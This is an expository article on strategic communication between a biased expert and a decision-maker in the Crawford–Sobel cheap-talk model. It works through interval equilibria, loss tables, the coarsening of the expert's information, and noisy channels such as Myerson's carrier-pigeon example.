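# Noisy channels, mediators and binding decision rules as alternatives to limiting what a biased expert knows

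## Why a biased expert's advice loses information, and four ways to change it

In economics, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, that nobody can verify and that binds no one. The theory of cheap talk deals with a common situation in which one person (the decision-maker) has to make a decision, another (the expert) knows the facts on which the right decision depends, and the two want different things. For example, a treasury sets the budget of a spending agency that knows its own programmes better and would like more money for them. A company's headquarters decides how much capacity to build in a region whose manager knows the local suppliers and crews, and who also enjoys running a large division. Lobbying, management consulting and financial advice often have the same structure. The expert has a reason to distort the facts, the decision-maker knows this and discounts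 what she hears, and information is lost as a result.

One remedy is to limit what the expert learns, since a manager with only a rough idea of local conditions has less information to use strategically. Economists have also studied three remedies that don't limit what the expert knows: a noisy channel, a mediator who makes the advice less precise, and a decision rule that the decision-maker commits to in advance. All four address the same failure of communication.

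### The model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard account, which economists call the Crawford–Sobel model. An expert learns a fact and sends a message. A decision-maker reads the message and chooses an action, which affects how well both of them do.

Most applications use a simple version, the uniform-quadratic model. In it, the fact is a number θ, called the state, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker picks an action y, also a number. Her loss is (y − θ)², so she wants the action to equal the state. The expert's loss is (y − θ − b)², so he wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, which is his bias. Both parties know b, but only the expert knows θ.

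The model leaves out several things that help in real life. The decision-maker cannot pay for good advice or check it afterwards, and the expert has no reputation to lose. The expert also speaks only once. This matters because, as Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, two parties can sometimes do better by talking back and forth over several rounds than with a single message.

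With no advice at all, the decision-maker's best choice is the middle of the range, y = 1/2. Her expected squared error is then the variance of a number spread evenly over 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or 0.0833. That is the loss any advice has to beat. ("Loss" without further qualification will mean the decision-maker's expected squared error. Lower is better.)

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the decision-maker believes whatever the expert reports. Let the expert's bias b be 0.1 and the true state be 0.5. He wants the action 0.6, so he reports 0.6 and gets it. But she knows his bias, so she starts subtracting 0.1 from every report. A report of 0.6 now gets him only 0.5, so he reports 0.7 instead. She then subtracts 0.2, he adds 0.3, and the adjustments never stop, because he can report a higher number as easily as a lower one.

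A cleverer code would not help. Take any language in which each state has its own message, and suppose the decision-maker decodes it correctly. The message for θ then leads to the action θ, and the message for θ + b leads to the action θ + b, which is exactly what the expert wants when the state is θ. So he sends that message instead, and the code stops meaning what she took it to mean. (Very near the top of the range there is no state as high as θ + b, but he still gains by overstating a little.)

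The argument depends on messages having no direct effect on the expert's payoff. This holds in the Crawford–Sobel model, where messages also have no meaning beyond how the expert uses them, and full revelation is impossible for any positive b. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes related work by Kartik and co-authors in which lying lowers the expert's payoff or some listeners are credulous. Full revelation then becomes possible if the scale has no upper end.

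### What the expert can still say credibly

The expert can still convey coarser information. Suppose he has two messages, "low" and "high", and the decision-maker answers each with some action. The expert prefers whichever action is closer to θ + b. If he prefers the higher action in one state, he also prefers it in every higher state, so he says "low" when the state is below a single cut-off and "high" when it is above.

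With b = 0.1, the cut-off between "low" and "high" is 0.3. The decision-maker then responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An expert who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between these actions, so he has no reason to prefer either word. A cut-off of 0.5 would be unstable. The decision-maker would respond with 0.25 or 0.75, and an expert who sees 0.45 would say "high" because he wants 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75. So would every expert who sees a state above 0.4. Once "high" meant "above 0.4", the decision-maker would change her actions to 0.2 and 0.7, and experts who see states between 0.35 and 0.4 would also switch to "high". Further adjustments would move the cut-off from 0.35 to 0.325 and eventually to 0.3.

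The same condition governs any number of messages. Let the cut-offs be t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. The decision-maker answers each message with the midpoint of its interval. At a cut-off tᵢ the expert must be indifferent between the action just below and the action just above, so his ideal action must sit halfway between them:

tᵢ + b = ½ [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

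tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. An expert who wants high actions can be precise about low states, because a low report goes against his interest and is easy to believe. His reports of high states have to be vague. If "high" covered only a narrow band at the top, the action that followed would be so high that he would also want to report "high" when the state was middling.

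Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form well beyond the uniform-quadratic case. An equilibrium consists of a rule for sending messages and a rule for acting on them, where neither party gains by changing only their own rule. The proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, confirming that the theorem is correct.

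### How much gets through

The growing intervals have to fit between 0 and 1, and this limits how many there can be. With j intervals, as Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out, the i-th has length

1/j + 2b(2i − j − 1).

The lowest interval is the shortest, with length 1/j − 2b(j − 1). This length must be positive, so an equilibrium with j intervals exists only if b < 1/(2j(j − 1)). The bias must be below 1/4 for two intervals, 1/12 for three, and 1/24 for four. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the decision-maker ignores them.

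The loss follows from the lengths. Within an interval of length ℓ the decision-maker's expected squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so her total loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals. With the lengths above, the sum comes to

1/(12j²) + b²(j² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if she could divide the range into j equal intervals. The second is the extra loss from the intervals being unequal, and it grows with the square of the bias. A larger bias therefore makes a given number of intervals less useful, and it also lowers the number that can exist. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) lists both effects among the model's general properties.

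The formulas give these values at a few levels of bias, taking the largest possible number of intervals each time:

| Bias b | Intervals | Shortest and longest interval | Loss | Share of the no-advice loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 and 0.263 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.533 | 0.0159 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.0308 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.0608 | 27% |
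| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% |

Even a bias of one hundredth of the range leaves the expert with only seven distinguishable things to say.

The common example is the row for b = 0.1, a case Blume and colleagues also use. The expert says whether the state lies in [0, 0.3] or in [0.3, 1], the decision-maker responds with 0.15 or 0.65, and her loss is 37/1200, or 0.0308. Nearly all of this loss comes from the upper interval, where her expected squared error is 0.0408, compared with 0.0075 in the lower one. If the expert were willing to split the range at its midpoint, two messages would be enough to reduce the decision-maker's loss to 0.0208.

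In this model, the cut-off at b = 1/4 is specific to plain talk. Goltsman and colleagues show that with a mediator or a binding rule, advice becomes worthless only once the bias passes 1/2.

### The expert loses too

It would be natural to think of the expert as the winner here, since he is the one who shades the truth. On average he gains nothing by it. The decision-maker knows which habits of speech she is facing, so the action she takes after each message equals the average state given that message. Her errors upwards and downwards cancel out. Writing E for the expected value, the expert's expected loss is

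E(y − θ − b)² = E(y − θ)² − 2b·E(y − θ) + b².

The middle term is zero because the errors cancel, so the expert's expected loss is the decision-maker's loss plus b². At b = 0.1, it is 0.0408 with two intervals and 0.0933 with babbling. It would be 0.01 if the expert could bind himself to full honesty.

Before he learns the state θ, the expert wants the conversation to be as informative as possible, just as the decision-maker does. Once he knows θ, however, a small exaggeration looks profitable, and he cannot credibly promise in advance to resist it. A remedy both sides would accept is still possible because, before the expert learns the state, they rank ways of communicating in the same order, even though they disagree about the best action in every state.

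The equality depends on the decision-maker responding optimally to what she hears. Goltsman and colleagues note that it can fail under a binding rule, because the action the rule assigns to a report need not equal the average state given that report.

### Babbling, and which equilibrium to expect

Babbling is always an equilibrium, however small the bias. If the decision-maker ignores every message, the expert has no reason to make his messages informative, and if they are uninformative, she is right to ignore them. More generally, when the bias allows at most N intervals, there is one equilibrium for each number of intervals from 1 to N. At b = 0.1, the two equilibria are babbling, with a loss of 0.0833, and the split at 0.3, with a loss of 0.0308. A comparison between plain talk and any remedy depends on which equilibrium one expects people to play.

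Economists usually pick the equilibrium with the most intervals. It is the best one for both parties before the expert learns the state. Jain and Roy show that whenever the bias permits one more interval, adding it lowers the loss. (The finer equilibrium does not simply subdivide the coarser one. At b = 0.05 the two-interval equilibrium cuts the range at 0.4, while the three-interval equilibrium cuts it at 0.133 and 0.467, so a decision-maker who moves to three intervals can no longer tell whether the state is above 0.4. She is still better off on average.)

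Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, are not convinced by the appeal to mutual benefit, because the expert speaks after learning the state and may by then prefer babbling. In the common example, an expert who sees a state of 0.4 wants an action of 0.5, which is what babbling gives him. With two intervals he gets 0.65. Experts who see any state between 0.225 and 0.475, a quarter of the range, would prefer babbling. Other standard criteria do not settle which equilibrium to expect either. Those that restrict how a listener may interpret unexpected messages rule nothing out, because any equilibrium can be rewritten so that no message is unexpected. A stricter test due to Farrell rejects every equilibrium in the uniform-quadratic model whenever there is more than one.

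Their own criterion, "no incentive to separate", applies only to the expert who sees the lowest state, 0. An equilibrium passes if he does at least as well in it as he would by proving that the state is 0. At b = 0.1, his ideal action is 0.1. Proving the state would lead to an action of 0, which misses his ideal by 0.1. Babbling leads to 0.5, which misses by 0.4, so it fails the test. The split at 0.3 leads to 0.15, which misses by only 0.05, so it passes. In the uniform-quadratic model, and in others that satisfy a regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

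The best argument that Chen and colleagues offer for letting this one expert's preferences settle the matter comes from slightly more realistic versions of the game. In one, a few experts always tell the truth and a few decision-makers always believe what they are told. In another, the expert faces a small penalty for lying. If higher states go with higher messages, the equilibria of these games approach ones that pass the test as the honest and trusting players become vanishingly rare or the penalty shrinks towards zero. That makes the most informative equilibrium a reasonable prediction but hardly a certain one, because two people who have come to distrust each other are also playing an equilibrium. The figure of 0.0308 assumes the most informative equilibrium, so a remedy that beats it does better than plain talk at its best.

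### Four places to intervene

The expert learns a fact and sends a message. The decision-maker receives a message, which may differ from the one he sent, and then acts. Each of the four methods changes one part of this process.

- **What the expert learns.** The decision-maker can arrange for him to find out only which of several groups of states has occurred, a step called coarsening, or more generally to receive a blurred signal of the state.
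- **What arrives.** She can listen through a noisy channel, which with a known probability loses his message or replaces it with a random one.
- **Who relays it.** A mediator can hear the expert in private and then recommend an action to her by a rule fixed in advance, which may involve chance, and she remains free to ignore the recommendation.
- **What the decision-maker has promised.** She can commit beforehand to a rule that assigns an action to every report and then carry out that action whatever she has come to believe, an arrangement that economists call arbitration.

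Each of the four changes makes it easier for the expert to be honest but has a drawback. Coarsening the expert's information discards knowledge about the state before anyone can use it, and a noisy channel sometimes destroys a useful message. A mediator who blurs his recommendations withholds part of what he has heard. A binding rule limits the decision-maker's freedom, so she must sometimes take the prescribed action even though the expert's report shows that another would suit her better.

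These sacrifices help by changing the indifference condition that fixed the cut-off at 0.3. Under plain talk, an expert who sees a state just above the cut-off compares two actions and picks the higher, and the intervals have to stretch until he is no longer tempted to do so. If he cannot tell states just above the cut-off from states well below it, he has to choose one message for the whole group, and a message that would tempt him in some of those states may be worse for him on average. Noise, mediation and binding rules leave him fully informed but change the actions that his messages lead to. For instance, a decision-maker who hears "low" through a noisy channel cannot tell whether the message is genuine, so she chooses a somewhat higher action than she would if she were sure, which is closer to what the expert wants in low states.

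## The case for limiting what the expert knows

An expert who knows the state exactly can exaggerate slightly, and small exaggerations undermine plain talk. If he has only a rough idea of the state, he can tell only large lies, which may lead to a higher action than even he wants. Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, showed that communication can be at its best when the expert is imperfectly informed. The improvement is large in the uniform-quadratic model, and it is the benchmark for noisy channels, mediators and binding decision rules.

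### Why a coarsely informed expert tells the truth

Suppose the range of states from 0 to 1 is divided into several groups, and the expert learns only which group contains the true state. He names a group, and if the decision-maker believes him, she takes the action equal to that group's average. Let m be the average of the group that contains the true state. The expert's expected loss from an action y is then (y − m − b)² plus the variance of the state within that group. He can't influence the variance, so he behaves as if he knew the state was exactly m, and he wants the action m + b.

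If he is honest he gets m, which is too low for him by b. If he names the next group up, whose average is m′, he gets m′, which is too high for him by m′ − m − b. Honesty is at least as good for him when the second error is no smaller than the first:

m′ − m − b ≥ b, or m′ − m ≥ 2b.

Naming a group even further up would overshoot the expert's preferred action by more, and naming a lower group would move the action away from it. So he tells the truth as long as the averages of neighbouring groups are at least 2b apart.

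Plain talk has to meet a much stricter condition, because it must satisfy an expert who knows that the state is right at a cut-off. At b = 0.1, the two intervals of plain talk have averages of 0.15 and 0.65, which are 0.5 apart. A gap of 0.2 would be enough for an expert who knew only which interval the state was in, so the decision-maker can let such an expert distinguish more groups.

She also loses nothing by limiting his knowledge in the right way. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study an expert who publicly commits to a method of investigation and then reports the result by cheap talk. They show that if such an expert holds back some of what he finds, he could convey the same information by investigating less and reporting everything.

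At b = 0.1, five equal groups meet the condition. Their averages are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, exactly 2b apart, and the decision-maker's loss is 1/300, or 0.0033. Under plain talk, her loss is 0.0308, about nine times as much. The expert's expected loss is still hers plus b², so it also falls, from 0.0408 to 0.0133.

When neighbouring averages are exactly 2b apart, the expert is indifferent between honesty and naming the next group up. A small change to the group widths removes this indifference. Widths of 0.197, 0.205, 0.196, 0.205 and 0.197 put every pair of neighbouring averages slightly more than 0.2 apart, so the expert strictly prefers to be honest, and the loss still rounds to 0.0033.

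A decision-maker could also let the expert decide instead of taking advice. The expert would always choose θ + b, so the decision-maker's loss would be b², or 0.01 in the common example. That is better than plain talk, and Dessein found in 2002 that delegating to a perfectly informed expert beats communication when the two parties' preferences are not too far apart. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, reports that the ranking reverses once the decision-maker can restrict the precision of the expert's information. In the example, restricting it gives a loss of 0.0033, a third of the loss under delegation. The ratio is the same whenever 1/(2b) is a whole number of at least 2, because that many equal groups then fit and the loss is b²/3. Ivanov adds that informational control and delegation can be complements or substitutes, depending on how far the decision-maker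 can narrow the set of actions open to the expert.

### Choosing the groups

When 1/(2b) is not a whole number, equal groups may put the averages further apart than necessary. At b = 0.2 the averages must be at least 0.4 apart. Three equal groups have averages only a third apart, so the expert would exaggerate. Two equal halves work, with a loss of 0.0208. Three unequal groups with cuts at 0.2 and 0.8 also work, with averages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and reduce the loss to 0.0193. The expert is then precise about very low and very high states and vague about the wide middle, whereas plain talk is precise only at the bottom. A three-way split of this kind beats two halves up to a bias of about 0.202. Beyond that, the outer groups have to be so narrow that two halves are better.

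A group can include states from separate intervals. Jain and Roy credit Ambrus and Zhao (2026) with showing that "nonmonotone" garbling, in which a higher state may produce a lower signal, can help even in the uniform-quadratic model. This is surprising because mixing high states with low ones seems to discard information without any benefit. A case with b = 0.13 shows how it can help.

The averages must now be at least 0.26 apart, which is impossible with four intervals. The averages of two neighbouring intervals are half their combined width apart, so the bottom two intervals would need a combined width of at least 0.52, and so would the top two, which exceeds the full range of 1. The best division into intervals is three equal groups, with a loss of 0.0093.

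Now let the outer groups be [0, 0.22] and [0.78, 1], and divide the middle at 0.5. The four averages are 0.11, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.89. The two middle averages are further apart than they need to be, but each is slightly too close to its outer neighbour. Exchanging two thin slices between the middle groups fixes this. States from 0.42 to 0.44 now count as "upper middle" and states from 0.56 to 0.58 count as "lower middle", so the middle averages move to 0.37 and 0.63 and every gap becomes exactly 0.26. The middle reports are a little less accurate, but the expert can now report all four groups honestly, and the loss is 0.0069, a quarter less than with three equal intervals. Lyu and Suen mention parallel work by Kreutzkamp and by Lou, both from 2022, which finds that the best information structures have this general form, with one stretch of states feeding two overlapping groups.

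No grouping helps once the bias exceeds 1/4, because the group averages would have to be more than 1/2 apart for the expert to name the right group. With three groups, the lowest and highest averages would have to be more than 1 apart, but the whole range is only 1 long. With two groups, let p be the probability of the group with the lower average. That average is at least p/2, which it reaches if the group consists of the lowest states, and the other group's average is at most (1 + p)/2. The two averages can therefore be at most 1/2 apart, so the expert would always name the higher group. The same bound applies to scattered groups and random signals.

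Coarsening therefore stops working at the same level of bias as plain talk, but much more abruptly. The table compares the two, using the groups described above.

| Bias b | What the expert can tell apart | Loss with a coarsely informed expert | Loss with plain talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 equal groups | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 10 equal groups | 0.0008 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 5 equal groups | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
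| 0.2 | 3 groups, cut at 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.0193 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 2 equal groups | 0.0208 | 0.0833 |
| above 0.25 | nothing useful | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The decision-maker needs to know the bias fairly well to get these results. Suppose she sets up five equal groups for a bias of 0.1, then learns too late to change them that the true bias is 0.12. The expert can now report all five groups credibly only if their averages are at least 0.24 apart, but they are 0.2 apart. At most, he can credibly report whether the state is in the lowest two groups or the highest three, and her loss rises to 0.0233. Four equal groups would have kept him honest for any bias up to 0.125, with a loss of 0.0052.

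### A choice between two actions

Many decisions are a plain yes or no, such as whether to buy a piece from an art dealer. In this example from *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2025), the piece is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or an obvious fake. If it sells, an original is worth 1 to both the dealer and the buyer. A good fake is worth 1 to the dealer and −5 to the buyer. An obvious fake is worth −5 to the buyer and also −5 to the dealer, who is likely to lose his reputation over it. If there is no sale, both get 0.

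A dealer who can tell originals, good fakes and obvious fakes apart will recommend good fakes just as he does originals. A buyer who trusted him would lose 2 on average, so she never buys and both get nothing. A dealer might instead know from his source whether the piece is genuine but be unable to judge the quality of a fake. He would then lose 2 on average by selling a fake, because it might be an obvious one. He therefore recommends only originals, the buyer believes him, and each expects to gain 1/3.

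Arieli and colleagues prove that when the decision-maker has only two actions to choose from, any limit on the expert's knowledge that makes him strictly better off leaves her at least as well off. This is because in the best equilibrium she either ignores him or does what he recommends. If she already follows a fully informed expert, he gets his preferred action in every state, and no limit can improve on that. So a limit can help him only if she used to ignore him and now follows him, which she does only if it is good for her.

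The reverse does not hold. If the buyer lost only 0.5 on a good fake, she would buy when a fully informed dealer advised it, expecting a gain of 1/6 while he expected 2/3. With a dealer who couldn't tell good fakes from bad ones, each would expect 1/3, so she would want to limit his knowledge and he would object. The uniform-quadratic model has no such disputes, because both sides rank ways of communicating in the same order before the expert learns anything.

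Arieli and colleagues also point out that a decision-maker with three or more equally informed experts does not need to limit what they know. She can act on whatever state the majority reports. If the others tell the truth, no single expert can change the outcome by lying, so none has a reason to lie. This is an equilibrium even if all the experts share the same bias, though it would fail if they agreed to lie together.

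### Coarse information and unreliable information

Not every kind of ignorance makes an expert more honest. Suppose his source gives the true state with probability 1 − ε and otherwise gives a random number between 0 and 1, and he can't tell which has happened. When the source reads s, his best estimate of the state is (1 − ε)s + ε/2, which allows for the chance that the reading is worthless. The decision-maker makes the same allowance when she acts on his advice, so overstating the reading by 0.1 raises her action by less than 0.1. He still wants an action b above his estimate, so he has to overstate the reading by more than b. Measured in readings, his bias is b/(1 − ε), and the conversation works as if he knew the state exactly and had that larger bias.

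With b = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the effective bias is 0.125. The cut-off falls from 0.3 to 0.25 and the loss rises from 0.0308 to 0.0533. Most of the increase comes directly from the bad readings, which would have raised the loss to 0.0497 even if the cut-off had stayed at 0.3. The remaining 0.0036 arises because the lower cut-off makes the expert's message less informative. Once ε reaches 0.6, the effective bias is 1/4 and the expert can no longer say anything credible.

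Both experts know less than the true state, but their estimates behave in opposite ways. Five groups leave the expert with five widely separated estimates and nothing in between, so the smallest lie he can tell is a big one. An unreliable source pulls his estimates closer together and leaves as many of them as before. (Randomness that enters after he has spoken, in a noisy channel, has different effects again.)

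The outcome also changes if the expert knows when he is ignorant. *Strategic Transmission of Costly Information* (Austen-Smith, 1994) considers an expert who must pay to do research, where only he knows whether he has done it. This private knowledge can keep advice informative at biases above 1/4, at least when an expert who has done the research can prove that he did it, but not what he found.

For example, suppose b = 0.3, a bias at which a fully informed expert can convey nothing, and the expert is uninformed with probability 3/8. If he is informed and the state is above 0.2, he proves that he did the research. If the state is below 0.2, he stays silent, and the decision-maker can't tell him from an uninformed expert. The average state is 0.6 when he offers proof and 0.4 when he is silent, so the decision-maker chooses those actions. An informed expert who sees a state of 0.2 wants 0.5,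 halfway between them, so he is indifferent and the cut-off holds. The arrangement depends on proof, because an uninformed expert would like an action of 0.8 and would claim to have done the research if a bare claim were enough. The loss is 0.0733, modestly below the 0.0833 when the expert conveys nothing.

### Keeping the expert ignorant

Ivanov describes informational control as restricting the precision of the expert's information "without learning its content". This requirement is demanding because the decision-maker must be able to shape what the expert finds out but unable to find it out herself. If she could see which group the state was in, she would not need him to tell her. For instance, a company's headquarters might install a gauge at a remote site that shows only five readings and that only the regional manager can read. If an outside firm could send the readings straight to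 headquarters, there would be no reason to ask the manager. Headquarters can also do little to limit the information of a manager who has run the site for ten years and already knows the answer in detail.

The expert is also strongly tempted to learn more than he is supposed to. In the common example, suppose he secretly learns the exact state while the decision-maker still believes he knows only which of five groups it is in. Whenever the state is in the upper half of any group but the top one (40% of the time), he names the next group up. His loss falls from 0.0133 to 0.0053, while hers rises from 0.0033 to 0.0113, slightly above what it would be if she let him decide everything. If she learns that he is fully informed, they are back to plain talk, and both are worse off than when he knew only the group.

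This is why a promise to remain ignorant is not enough. The expert would gladly make the promise before he learns anything, since both sides do better if he keeps it, but once the decision-maker believes him, he does better by breaking it. Lyu and Suen therefore treat an expert who can commit neither to a particular investigation nor to honest reporting as if he were fully informed, provided that information costs him nothing. In their own model, the decision-maker knows how the expert investigated, but only the expert sees the result.

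When information is costly, nobody has to enforce a limit on what the expert knows, because he has no reason to learn details that would not change what he says. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) studies an expert who chooses what to learn, at a cost, before giving advice. In the uniform-quadratic version, where he can divide the possible states into any finite set of groups, an expert who wants higher actions can be more precise when he recommends a high action than when he recommends a low one, whereas a fully informed expert under plain talk is more precise when he recommends a low one.

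## The case for a noisy channel

Limiting what the expert knows works only as long as he doesn't find out more. A noisy channel leaves him fully informed but makes his messages unreliable. This can help, even though it sounds like it would make poor advice worse. Blume and colleagues trace the idea to Roger Myerson, whose 1991 game theory textbook has an example about a carrier pigeon.

### A pigeon that arrives half the time

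The state is either A or B, with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. The decision-maker chooses between three actions, X, Y and Z. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives the payoffs, with the expert's first and the decision-maker's second (here, higher is better):

| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

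She would like X in state A and Z in state B, and Y is a safe compromise. With no advice she picks Y, which gives her 2, because either X or Z would give her only 1.5 on average. Y gives the expert 1 on average.

Suppose the expert has a pigeon that always arrives, and he sends it only in state A. When it arrives, she chooses X. When it doesn't, she knows the state is B and chooses Z, which gives him 0. He would get 1 by sending the pigeon in state B too, so he sends it in both states. She then learns nothing from its arrival and goes back to Y.

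The arrangement still fails if the expert sends the pigeon at random in one of the states. If arrival and silence led to different replies, the expert in state A would always choose the signal that led to the reply he preferred. The other signal could then come only from state B. She would answer it with Z, so he would avoid it in state B too.

Now suppose the pigeon gets through only half the time. The expert again sends it in state A and not in state B. If it arrives, she knows the state is A and chooses X. If it doesn't, either the state is B or the pigeon got lost. The probability of A is then 1/3, so Y and Z are equally good for her, and she can choose Y.

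The expert now has no reason to cheat. In state B, staying silent gives him a payoff of 2, while sending the pigeon gives him an even chance of 1 or 2. In state A, sending it gives him an even chance of 2 or 0, while staying silent gives him 0. His average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, and hers rises from 2 to 2.25.

Silence no longer proves that the expert sent nothing. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, describe this as plausible deniability, since an expert who sent nothing can always claim that the pigeon got lost. If the pigeon were any more reliable, silence would be stronger evidence of state B, she would respond with Z, and he would start sending the pigeon in state B as well.

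### Noise in the uniform-quadratic model

Blume, Board and Kawamura applied the idea to the uniform-quadratic model in *Noisy talk*. The expert sends a number between 0 and 1 as his message. With probability ε the channel replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1; otherwise it arrives as he sent it. The decision-maker can't tell whether the message was replaced. The numbers are only labels, so a message of 0.8 need not mean that the state is 0.8.

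An error is equally likely whatever message the expert sends, and his choice makes no difference if one occurs, so he picks his message as if it were certain to arrive. At a cut-off between two groups of states, his ideal action must therefore lie halfway between the actions that the two groups' messages lead to, as it would without noise.

With a noisy channel, the decision-maker has to allow for the chance that a message arrived by mistake. Such a message carries no information, and the average state is then 1/2, so she moves her reply towards 1/2. This raises her reply to a "low" message, which is what the expert wants. He is therefore more willing to say "low", and "low" can cover more states.

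For high states the effect goes the wrong way, because her reply to a "high" message goes down and he wants it to go up. The size of these shifts depends on how many of the available messages each group of states uses. If a group has length ℓ and average state m, and it uses a share λ of all messages, then a share λ of the errors will look like messages from that group. Her reply is

[(1 − ε)ℓm + ελ/2] / [(1 − ε)ℓ + ελ].

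If λ is close to zero, the reply is simply m, because an error almost never produces one of that group's messages.

With b = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and two groups of states, the cut-off between the groups depends on how many messages each group uses. If the "high" group uses almost all the messages, nearly every error looks like "high", and the cut-off falls from 0.3 to 0.29. If the "low" group uses almost all of them, the cut-off rises to 0.344. Information theory also studies how to choose a code for a noisy channel, but for people who want to understand each other. With a biased expert, the code also affects how much the expert is willing to reveal.

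Blume and colleagues call the second arrangement front-loading. It keeps "high" messages free of doubt and confines the uncertainty to "low" ones, where it does some good. With only two groups, it still raises the decision-maker's loss at this bias, from 0.0308 under plain talk to 0.0344, because the plain-talk cut-off was already good enough and the errors add substantially to the loss. Noise helps at b = 0.1 by making a third group possible.

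### The example with a bias of 0.1

Suppose the channel replaces one message in 126. The expert sets aside two messages, one for states from 0.04 to 0.32 and one for states above 0.32. If the state is below 0.04, he picks at random from the other messages.

There are infinitely many messages, so a random replacement is practically never one of the two reserved ones. When the decision-maker receives a reserved message, she can trust it completely and replies with the midpoint of its group, 0.18 or 0.66. Any other message has a 5/6 chance of coming from the expert, in which case the average state is 0.02, and a 1/6 chance of being an error, in which case the average is 0.5. Her best reply is therefore 5/6 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.10.

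The expert must be indifferent at both cut-offs:

- At 0.04 he wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.10 and 0.18.
- At 0.32 he wants 0.42, which is halfway between 0.18 and 0.66.

Both conditions hold, so this is an equilibrium. The decision-maker's loss is 36/1200, or 0.0300, compared with 37/1200 under plain talk.

Under plain talk, three intervals would not fit at this bias, because each has to be 0.4 longer than the one below it. In the example, the lengths are 0.04, 0.28 and 0.68. The third is still 0.4 longer than the second, but the second is only 0.24 longer than the first. The noise allows this smaller difference because it raises the lowest action from 0.02, the midpoint of the lowest interval, to 0.10.

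Blume and colleagues separate the change in the loss into three parts:

| What changes | Change in loss | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain talk | | 0.0308 |
| The expert uses three groups (strategic effect) | −0.0028 | 0.0280 |
| Some messages go astray (direct effect) | +0.0004 | 0.0285 |
| She can't tell which ones (distortion effect) | +0.0015 | 0.0300 |

The figures are rounded. The first step assumes that the expert uses the three groups even when the channel makes no errors, which he would not do. The second assumes that the decision-maker can recognise an error. Most of the loss from noise comes from the last step, in which she has to reply with 0.10 to messages that usually mean a state of about 0.02. But the expert uses the lowest group only because she replies in this way, so she can't remove the distortion and keep the benefit.

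The net gain is less than 3% of the loss under plain talk. The expert gains the same amount, because his loss is still hers plus b². For comparison, an expert who could tell apart only five groups of states would reduce her loss to 0.0033.

### How much noise is useful

At almost every bias below 1/2, a small enough amount of noise allows an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any equilibrium of plain talk. The exceptions are biases of 1/(2N²) for whole numbers N above 1 (1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on), where no channel can improve on plain talk.

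Between the exceptions, noise helps either by allowing an extra group at the bottom, as at b = 0.1, or by widening the bottom group, as at b = 0.2. With plain talk at b = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.1, so the expert can convey very little information. If the channel replaces one message in 16, the cut-off moves to 0.2, the two replies are 0.2 and 0.6, and the loss falls from 0.0608 to 0.0533.

Blume and colleagues derive the best noise level for each bias. The resulting loss is b(1 − b)/3, the lowest a mediator could achieve, so no other way of using a noisy channel can do better.

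| Bias b | Best noise level ε | Loss at that level | Loss with plain talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 0.14% | 0.0158 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 0.79% | 0.0300 | 0.0308 |
| 0.2 | 6.25% | 0.0533 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 13.5% | 0.0700 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 19.6% | 0.0800 | 0.0833 |

The gain from noise is too small to matter at low biases. It is largest at a bias of 1/4, where plain talk has just stopped conveying any information.

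When the expert's bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, any amount of noise is better than none. Suppose the expert says "low" only in a tiny range of states near 0. Under plain talk, the decision-maker would reply to "low" with an action close to 0 and to "high" with one close to 1/2. An expert who saw a state of 0 would then say "high" if his bias was above 1/4, because his ideal action would be closer to 1/2 than to 0. With noise and front-loading, almost every "low" message the decision-maker received would be an error, so she would reply with slightly less than 1/2. The expert's ideal action is lower still, so he prefers to say "low", both at 0 and in slightly higher states. The range expands until, at its upper edge, he is indifferent between the two messages. Even if the channel replaced 90% of messages, the loss at b = 0.3 would be 0.0820, slightly below the 0.0833 loss with no advice.

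This result partly holds outside the uniform-quadratic model. Blume and colleagues find that under fairly general preferences, noise still makes communication possible when the bias is slightly too large for plain talk to work. The decision-maker is then sure to gain, but the expert may not gain.

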